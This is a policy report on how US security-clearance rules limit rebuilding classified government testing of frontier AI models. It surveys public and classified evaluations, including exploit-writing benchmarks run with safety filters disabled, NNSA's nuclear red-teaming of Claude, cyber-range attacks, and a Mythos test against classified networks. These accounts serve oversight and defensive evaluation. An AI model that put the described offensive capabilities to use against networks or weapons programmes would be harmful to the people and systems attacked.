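# Security clearances as a constraint on restoring classified AI testing

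## How security clearances work

A security clearance is a government's official finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, some government tests of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) draw on classified information about weapons or cyber operations, or run on classified computers, and only people with a clearance can do that work. If a team of these testers breaks up and a later administration wants to rebuild it, the engineers and biologists it wants to hire may be willing to come, but many will never have held a clearance and others will have lost their access when they left government. They cannot start classified work until an agency decides it can trust them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, is already in roughly this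 position. It is rebuilding after staff reductions in 2025, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, said about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

For AI, the office in question is usually the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models with their developers' agreement. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency. NSA (2026) announced in October that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined CAISSI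 and CISA in issuing advice on AI incidents. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so it has the knowledge testers would need to check a model's answers about them. CAISSI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings such agencies together. Its first members in November 2024 included NSA and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

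### Levels of clearance

Officials classify information as Secret when its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret when the damage could be exceptionally grave. Confidential is a level below Secret. A Top Secret clearance also covers Secret and Confidential material.

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that agencies keep under special handling rules. Access to it is an extra approval, though people often describe it as a level above Top Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance can see SCI only after the responsible agency approves them for the particular compartment. The Energy Department uses its own names for clearances, L and Q, because nuclear weapons information falls under the Atomic Energy Act. The *FAQS* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations,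 equate L with Secret and Q with Top Secret.

The clearance level determines how deeply investigators look into a person's life. Agencies are moving from five investigative tiers to three. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, shows which tier goes with which clearance in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

| Clearance or approval | What it covers | Investigation |
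|---|---|---|
| Secret | General classified information up to Secret | Moderate Tier |
| L | Energy Department equivalent of Secret | Moderate Tier |
| Top Secret | General classified information up to Top Secret | High Tier |
| SCI | Compartmented intelligence material | High Tier |
| Q | Energy Department equivalent of Top Secret | High Tier |

The remaining tier, Low, covers jobs without access to classified information. A tester who works with intelligence on foreign cyber operations, or with nuclear weapons design data, would normally need a High Tier investigation, which is the slower of the two types that lead to a clearance.

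### Eligibility and access

The basic rules date from August 1995, when President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12968*. The order, since amended, separates two decisions that people usually treat as one when they talk about "having a clearance."

Eligibility is a finding about a person, which trained officials make after an investigation. They must be satisfied that the person's history shows loyalty, reliability, discretion and sound judgment, and they must resolve any doubts in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. Access is permission to see particular information. An agency may give it only to someone who has eligibility, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a "need to know", meaning that the holder of the information has decided the person needs that specific material for an official task. A tester with Top Secret eligibility may therefore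 be allowed to read the threat assessment behind a biological test but not a cyber file at the same level.

The procedures for ending eligibility and ending access also differ. When an agency denies or revokes eligibility, it must generally explain its reasons in writing, as far as national security permits, let the person reply, and allow an appeal to a panel of at least three members. When an agency decides only that an employee no longer needs access, that decision is discretionary and final under the order. A manager can end a tester's access by moving her to unclassified work, without questioning her trustworthiness, and she cannot appeal under the order.

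Two other provisions would limit any reserve of cleared AI experts. Agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work requires, and they may request eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need", unless every job at the agency requires it. The word "foreseeable" leaves some room to clear people ahead of a definite project, and the order expressly allows eligibility for one-time participation in a classified project, provided it expires on a fixed date or event. The order leaves much less room to clear a pool of experts simply because a future government might want them.

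Citizenship narrows the pool further, because only US citizens can hold full eligibility. If there are compelling reasons, an agency may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific program. The United States must be able to release the material to that person's own country, and investigators must be able to properly examine the person's previous ten years. Agency heads can make exceptions. Machine learning recruits internationally, so these rules are a real restriction on who can join a classified testing team.

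### Why a clearance needs a sponsor

The employing organisation, known as the sponsor, decides whether a position needs access to classified information and then starts the clearance process for the person who will fill it. DCSA describes this requirement as "job-based". The sponsor may be a federal agency or a private employer with government approval to do classified work. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves, and a friend who has one cannot nominate them.

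Before a private employer can sponsor anyone, the government must approve the company itself, commonly through a "facility clearance". Federal regulations bar a contractor and its employees from classified information until then. The company cannot apply for this approval either. According to ClearedJobs.Net's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. A new AI evaluation firm would therefore need a sponsor of its own before it could request clearances for its testers, however skilled they were.

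Because access depends on sponsorship, a tester who resigns loses it. The 1995 order requires an agency to terminate access once the need for it ends, and the need ends with the job. A former tester cannot read even the classified reports she wrote herself. Her eligibility, which is the finding that she is trustworthy, can stay on file, but it gives her no access without a sponsor. A new sponsor may be able to use it, subject to time limits and checks.

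Defense Department data managers look for breaks in service and withdraw the eligibility of people who have left. A later employer can ask DCSA to recertify it where appropriate. Someone who leaves before a decision is made has no eligibility to recertify. Her record is marked "Loss of Jurisdiction", and DCSA resumes the case only after a new employer has added her to its rolls and asked for a decision.

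### One applicant, step by step

When CAISSI wants to hire an engineer for tests that use SCI, the Commerce Department acts as her sponsor. It makes her a conditional offer, then decides what level of investigation she needs. She fills out a long electronic questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which covers where she has lived, worked and studied, among many other things. She also signs releases so that investigators can obtain her records, and gives her fingerprints. The department checks the package and returns it to her if something is missing. A simpler form is being introduced, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of them in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

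DCSA then usually investigates the applicant. It does about 95% of federal investigations, according to GAO, though about two dozen other bodies can also investigate, including several intelligence agencies that vet their own people. DCSA's investigators, who are federal employees or contractors, search the records of courts, police forces, employers, schools and creditors. They may talk to the applicant's friends, neighbours, landlords and colleagues, and may interview her about her answers. If she has lived in several places, several investigators can work on her case at once. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, they then return the finished report to the sponsoring agency.

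She may be able to start before that. An agency can decide early, from the most informative record checks, that a person may begin work. This is called a preliminary determination. It gives her no access to classified information, so she could only write test software or run unclassified evaluations. If certain parts of the investigation have come back clean, the sponsor can also grant temporary eligibility, or an interim clearance, which allows limited classified work.

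Adjudication, the decision on eligibility, comes next. Adjudicators weigh the favourable and unfavourable facts against common guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the system. GAO reports that most agencies decide on their own employees, so Commerce would ordinarily decide for a CAISSI engineer. DCSA decides for Defense Department civilians, service members and industry personnel, and for some other agencies. That workforce is so large that DCSA makes 85% of all federal clearance decisions, by its own count in *Personnel Vetting (PV)*.

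After a favourable decision at the Top Secret level, the engineer still needs approval for SCI. The 1995 order puts access to intelligence programs under procedures set by the head of the intelligence community, now the Director of National Intelligence, and the agency that owns the material can add conditions. According to DCSA, for example, some agencies require a polygraph examination before hiring, and some will not accept a person with foreign-born relatives. The engineer cannot request SCI approval herself, just as she could not request the clearance. Within the Defense Department, for instance, only the component with SCI responsibilities can ask for interim SCI eligibility. If the agency requires a polygraph, she takes it at this stage or earlier, depending on the agency's procedure.

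Finally she signs the nondisclosure agreement and receives access to what her work requires. If a test requires another agency's files, the people who hold them must confirm both her eligibility and her need to know before sharing them. This confirmation may matter as much as the clearance for CAISSI, because its classified subject matter comes largely from elsewhere in government.

Vetting continues after a person is cleared. For decades, investigators reinvestigated cleared people at fixed intervals. Agencies now use continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run throughout a person's service and alert the employer when something changes. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. DCSA counted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under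 continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025. Enrolment depends on working for the government, directly or through a contractor, so someone who leaves for an uncleared job ordinarily drops out of the checks that would have kept her file current.

### What "restoring capacity" means

To restore its classified AI testing, a government needs people with security clearances, secure rooms and computers, agreements with developers, and the authority to test. A shortage of any one can stop the work, and a later administration could lack all of them at once.

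It may be easier to borrow secure rooms and computers than to build them. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, which run under long-term government contracts, as outside assessors of AI evaluation standards. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. She argues that these centres already have the secure facilities and technical staff the work requires. She bases this on their past work in AI and cybersecurity generally, and does not say how many cleared staff they could spare or how many of their computers could run a frontier model.

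Developers have to consent, because no federal law obliges them to hand over a model before release. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the office that is now CAISI access to major models before and after publication, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says the new agreements "support testing in classified environments", which establishes only that such testing can happen. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models will undergo it.

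New clearances would not fix CAISSI's other problems. It has lost staff, has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

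Authority is also divided. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page assigns the office to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities and to coordinate with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations. For classified cyber benchmarks, the White House's June 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of NSA determine which models cross the threshold and gives Commerce, through NIST, a consulting role. Even with clearances, a secure room and a willing developer, a rebuilt CAISSI team would still need NSA's cooperation or a new presidential order to take a leading part in that work.

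## What the record of government AI tests shows about the need for cleared staff

What a rebuilt testing team could do while it waited for clearances depends on what it wanted to test. Engineers can measure much of a model's hacking ability on commercial cloud computers, using published software flaws. Checking a model's answers about warhead design requires someone who knows real designs, and that person needs a clearance. Most of the government tests on the public record look like the hacking example. Since June 2026, however, the White House has made part of the American programme classified, including cyber testing.

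### The steps of an evaluation

To test an AI model for a dangerous capability, testers choose a threat, write tasks and reference answers, get the model to show what it can do, score the results, judge what the scores mean in the real world, and tell the developer what they found. All these steps appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model that anybody can download and run.

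One threat CAISI considered was models writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer. It took tasks from ExploitBench, a public test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It reached American models through commercial cloud services, with the developers' outer filters switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The scoring checks each exploit for 16 signs of success, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the available signs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57.2%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber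 abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI published all of this, and the tasks, computers and scoring involved no classified material. A test designed to answer a different question could need cleared staff at any step.

| Step | When the people doing it need a clearance |
|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | The choice rests on intelligence, for example about which skills a hostile group lacks |
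| Writing tasks and reference answers | The correct answer, or the flaw in question, is classified |
| Drawing out capability | The model runs on classified computers, or the prompts contain classified details |
| Scoring | The grader must know a secret to tell a right answer from a wrong one |
| Judging real-world significance | The comparison is with actual defences or foreign weapons programmes |
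| Telling the developer | The findings are classified, so the recipients need clearances too |

A physicist who marks a model's answer about weapons design as correct may confirm a secret, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. If the answers or the marks could be classified, they have to stay on classified computers. The engineer running the model then needs a clearance to use those computers, even if they know no physics.

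CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not rely on this kind of judgement. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate. This is enough to test a model's safeguards, but it cannot show whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. Assessing that is the part of the work most likely to need specialists with access to restricted knowledge.

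### The nuclear tests by NNSA and Anthropic

The best-documented test that needed cleared people began in April 2024, when NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and NNSA's specialists looked for ways that people could use the model to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, during the pilot, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

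The NNSA staff who worked in that environment must have held clearances. Anthropic describes how the two sides divided the work but does not say which of its own employees, if any, were cleared. The division of work suggests that most of them did not need clearances.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team. Anthropic does not say whether the list was unclassified or only less highly classified. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

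NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier without NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from examples NNSA provided, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

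In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so the false-alarm rate was measured on only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations could have produced the same result. In real use, where harmful conversations are rare, that error rate would fill the queue with false alarms.

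The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's actual traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic corrected the labels with a second tool, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together. This required knowledge of current events but no nuclear secrets. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

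Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Anthropic did not disclose what the original pilot found. Outsiders therefore know roughly how well the filter worked on invented prompts, but not how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme without it.

The project shows a later government how a few cleared specialists can support a larger team without clearances. Anthropic's engineers could build and repair the classifier themselves because people who knew the secrets had spent a year with the model and could then write a list that was safe to share. New engineers could take over the software fairly easily, but NNSA would need cleared weapons experts to revise the list or check the labels for a new model.

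### Tests that used no classified material

A test can be secret without being classified. Developers may train their models, deliberately or by accident, on questions that have appeared online, which inflates the scores. Testers therefore keep some questions unpublished, or "held out". Ordinary confidentiality rules are enough to protect these questions, so the people who write the questions and run the tests need no clearance.

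CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, shows how much unpublished test questions can add. DeepSeek reported results level with those of American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran a broader set of tests, including non-public ones, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% against 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, it scored 44% against 60%. CAISI reached its conclusion about the length of the American lead, which mattered for national policy, with unclassified methods and rented computers.

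Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, has built "cyber ranges" that come closer to real attacks. A cyber range is a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

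The two institutes also concluded publicly that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the range had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers had deliberately included. Testers with clearances could go further, for instance by comparing the range with the defences of a particular government network, but someone without access to such information can still say a lot about the risk to a small business.

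For chemistry, the government has used a private company, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers. Scale worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. About 30 frontier models were tested on it and generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale has withheld the questions, and FedScoop does not mention whether the people who wrote them held clearances.

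Scale asked which national security field to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials with clearances can use what they know to choose a field without passing any of it on. A contractor who hears that chemistry is a priority learns very little about the intelligence behind the choice, if there was any.

CAISSI's own recruitment fits this pattern. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists US citizenship as a condition of employment, but not a security clearance. According to the page, the cyber team and the chemistry and biology team develop, run and interpret evaluations to understand effects on national security. Some of these jobs may still need clearances in practice. But as of September 30, 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, so waiting times for clearances could not have been keeping new people out.

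### How many tests were classified

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it is unclear how many needed cleared staff. NIST said that they included tests of models that developers had not released, but did not say how many of the evaluations were classified. None is publicly known to have been classified, though some may have been, because agencies do not usually announce classified tests. CAISI was assigned to lead unclassified evaluations, which suggests that classified ones were a small part of the total.

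CAISI has agreements with five leading developers. Three signed in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST has not said which of the five developers' models, if any, have gone through classified testing.

If CAISI needs classified expertise, it can turn to the other members of the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its founding members included the National Institutes of Health and CISA. NIST announced it as a way for members to contribute specialist knowledge and technical infrastructure, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. An Energy Department physicist can therefore judge a model's answers about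 weapons, and the Commerce Department doesn't have to hire and clear its own. CAISI would still need a few cleared people, because someone there has to read the physicist's findings and change the test accordingly.

Intelligence agencies conducted the known classified tests of recent models. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that by April 2026 NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability, but CISA did not. CAISI's scores for the model are public. Intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic to try a Mythos model on the government's highly secure systems, but the only public accounts of the results come from a senator and an unnamed official.

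Senator Mark Warner and an official gave different accounts of a classified test of Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner said at a hearing in June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Readers of CAISI's ExploitBench results can tell how far a model got, because the benchmark gives separate credit for triggering a flaw and for taking control of the program. But nobody outside government can tell which account of the classified test is more accurate.

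That test needed cleared people because its target was a classified network. CAISI had studied software flaws in the open, but a list of flaws in a classified network is a serious secret. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that NSA is also trying out Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. It is hard to see how uncleared staff could take part in that work.

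### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026, extended classified testing to the general hacking ability of commercial models. Until then, a developer could regard such testing as limited to nuclear weapons and the government's own networks. The order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

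The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order does not define this group, but the developer and the government can choose its members together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. President Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

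The choice of NSA followed a dispute inside the government. In May the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should evaluate models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). After Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments for a time, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the next month.

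Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that the memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI. As agencies put more models on classified networks, they will need people who can test them there. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments, according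 to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the order. The Next Web reported that the White House said in August it had finished the voluntary framework on time, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but did not publish the framework. On August 27 NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The White House has told developers that the programme will exclude open-weight models. CAISI's published reports have been mainly about Chinese open-weight models, so the classified programme would cover mainly the closed American models about which the public already has less independent information.

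### How the order widens the need for clearances

When CAISI runs ExploitBench, its engineers need skill with models and software. Much of the same work on the government's new benchmark also requires a clearance, because that benchmark is classified. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark with NSA, so the requirement affects them too, and CISA already has a backlog of hires waiting for clearances. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

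An agency that has a model for at most 30 days cannot spend part of that time waiting for a tester's clearance, so the testers must have clearances before the model arrives. When the order came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned that government hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for a crisis. His proposal, in Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, includes a reserve of experts whom the government has cleared in advance.

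Developers' staff may need clearances to learn what the government finds. Under the order, agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and officials decide what that means. Suppose NSA finds that a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The developer's engineers can change the training or add a filter only if they know what the model did. If NSA classifies the description, no one can explain the problem to those engineers until they have clearances and the company has government approval to handle classified material. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that developers without clearances may not learn the results, and that many security professionals at infrastructure companies will not either.

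A company could get a few employees cleared and send them to the briefings. This would work for a simple message, such as a notice that the model is above the threshold, but it would work badly for a technical fault, because the cleared employees could not give their colleagues the details needed to fix it. Large developers can more easily afford to keep cleared engineers on the relevant teams. A small developer might have to either delay its release while it waits for clearances or release the model without understanding the finding.

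NSA could reduce this burden by writing a less sensitive version of each finding, as NNSA did with its list of indicators in the nuclear project. The developer's ordinary engineers could then work from that version. The NSA staff writing these versions would need to understand both the classified benchmark and how developers train models. Such people are scarce, and a later government would find them the hardest staff to replace quickly.

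### What outsiders cannot check

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 includes enough detail for other researchers to find mistakes. CAISI described its computer settings and the budget it gave the model for each task. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly, and said it had committed to its set of tests beforehand. It also acknowledged that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Readers who disagree with the conclusion can repeat much of the work, but not PortBench.

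Outsiders can do none of this for the classified benchmark. They do not know what level of ability triggers the label or whether officials apply it equally to different companies. If testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, they could miss that it was dangerous, and nobody without a clearance could notice. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework in early September, amid allegations that it could conceal corruption and political manipulation of AI. These are allegations, but the secrecy makes them hard to disprove.

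Developers may not be able to check either. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that companies can decline the program but not the label, which NSA applies "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This slightly overstates his role, since the order has the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark jointly with NSA. But the director makes the final determination, and the order can be read as giving him the final say on the threshold too. The other agencies belong to the same administration, so they are not an outside check.

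There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. Hickok accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries learn which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the programme's main benefit may be giving the government an early view of new offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private. Neither argument justifies classifying everything. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported NSA's role in a June letter to the White House, but asked it to let CAISI work alongside NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

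Export controls offer a precedent for classifying only part of the material. For decades the government published the thresholds at which the rules applied to companies, such as key lengths for encryption, and kept its assessment methods classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the same for frontier AI, with a public test of computing power or capability to show developers whether they face a review, backed by a classified benchmark. A developer's ordinary engineers could then find out whether a review was likely, and a new administration could have uncleared staff run the public test while their clearances were pending.

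## What the rules say about granting, transferring and restoring a clearance

A tester who returns to government may not have to repeat the whole clearance process. If she has kept a clearance in another job, her new agency must normally accept it. If she has been away from cleared work, the vetting she needs depends largely on how long she was gone. For years, she needed a full new investigation if she had been away for more than 24 months. New standards raise that limit to five years, but agencies were still adopting them in late 2026. Neither limit applies to someone who has never held a clearance.

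### Where the rules come from

In 1994 Congress told the president to set procedures for access to classified information across the executive branch. Under that law, now in the U.S. Code, employees need a background investigation before they get access, "except as may be permitted by the President". President Clinton's 1995 order, published in the Federal Register, requires agencies to accept each other's investigations and eligibility decisions unless an agency has "substantial information" that a person may not meet the standards.

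Many agencies did not comply. Nextgov's *Clearance reform gets a boost* (2008) described agencies as often unwilling to accept one another's clearances, which left people waiting when they changed jobs. That year President George W. Bush repeated the duty to accept them in Executive Order 13467. The order also made the Director of National Intelligence the "Security Executive Agent", who sets clearance policy for the whole government through numbered directives.

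These rules give a president considerable freedom to speed up access. Under the U.S. Code, the director can waive investigative requirements or grant exceptions to them. The president can also permit access without an investigation, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered immediate interim clearances for some White House staff. A future administration that cared enough about AI testing could therefore shorten the wait for a few key people. Doing the same for a whole team would mean giving many unvetted people access to classified information.

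### Moving between agencies with a clearance

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the detailed transfer rules in Security Executive Agent Directive 7, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018). The directive uses the term "reciprocity" for one agency's acceptance of another's investigations and adjudications, while newer policy uses "transfer of trust".

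If a cyber specialist with Top Secret eligibility moves from NSA to CAISSI, Commerce's security office searches the government's clearance databases for her record. If it finds a decision at or above the level she needs, it must accept that decision within five business days. It may not ask her for a new Standard Form 86, reopen the old investigation or order new checks. It may ask what has changed since she last filled out the form and look into those changes. If her old investigation meets only part of the requirement, the office should have investigators fill the gaps without repeating work that is unlikely to produce a different answer.

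Commerce does not have to accept her clearance in any of these situations:

- Officials have new information suggesting that she may no longer meet the standards.
- Her last investigation is more than seven years old. Commerce may still accept it, but must then start a reinvestigation immediately.
- The agency that cleared her recorded an exception, such as a condition she has to meet.
- A law known as the Bond Amendment disqualifies her, for example because she served at least a year in prison for a crime, and the job involves SCI, special access programs or nuclear weapons information.
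- The Director of National Intelligence has approved extra requirements for the agency she is joining.
- Her eligibility was temporary, limited or for one occasion only.
- An agency has denied, revoked or suspended her eligibility. After a denial or revocation, she should normally remain ineligible for at least a year.

A missing polygraph is not on this list, so the agency cannot turn down a tester's clearance for lack of one. If the new job requires a polygraph, the agency must make a preliminary decision to accept her clearance and then schedule the examination. Its final decision depends on the results. If she has already taken a polygraph of the right type recently enough, the agency must accept it. Otherwise, the examination can delay her move into intelligence work.

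A tester can wait for weeks even when the agency meets the five-day deadline, because the deadline covers only part of the process. The five days start when the agency's security office receives the case, which may be well after the job offer. They exclude the polygraph, any extra checks, the separate assessment of whether she is suitable for federal employment, and the time needed to get her old file. The agency holding the file has ten business days to respond. If another organisation did the investigation, the request goes to that organisation, which has ten business days of its own.

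She also has little recourse if the agency refuses. Directive 7 creates no right that she could enforce in court, and the Director of National Intelligence settles disputes between agencies. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry association, complains that the directive leaves agencies too much room for interpretation. The Department of Commerce, CAISSI's parent department, says on its website in *Investigative Reciprocity* that a new employer "may accept" an earlier decision if no adverse information has emerged, whereas Directive 7 uses "shall". The website cannot override the directive, but a security officer who relied on it could overestimate their discretion. Nobody can reliably say how often agencies comply, because GAO has found the government's data on transfers too poor.

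The rules are easier for shorter contacts between agencies. If an Energy Department physicist currently has access to classified information, CAISSI must accept her clearance for a visit or an exchange of information, however old her investigation is, and may not ask her for updated security information. This rule does not cover people who have interim clearances, are on detail or are assigned to a task force. How much the rule helps the TRAINS Taskforce therefore depends on how the taskforce's members take part. An agency can probably use the easier rule to send a cleared expert to a meeting, but the ordinary transfer rules apply if the same expert moves to CAISSI for six months to mark test answers.

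### What happens when a tester leaves

On a tester's last day, a security officer debriefs her and reminds her that her nondisclosure agreement still binds her. She hands back her badges and any classified papers. Her access ends, and the agency updates her record in the clearance database.

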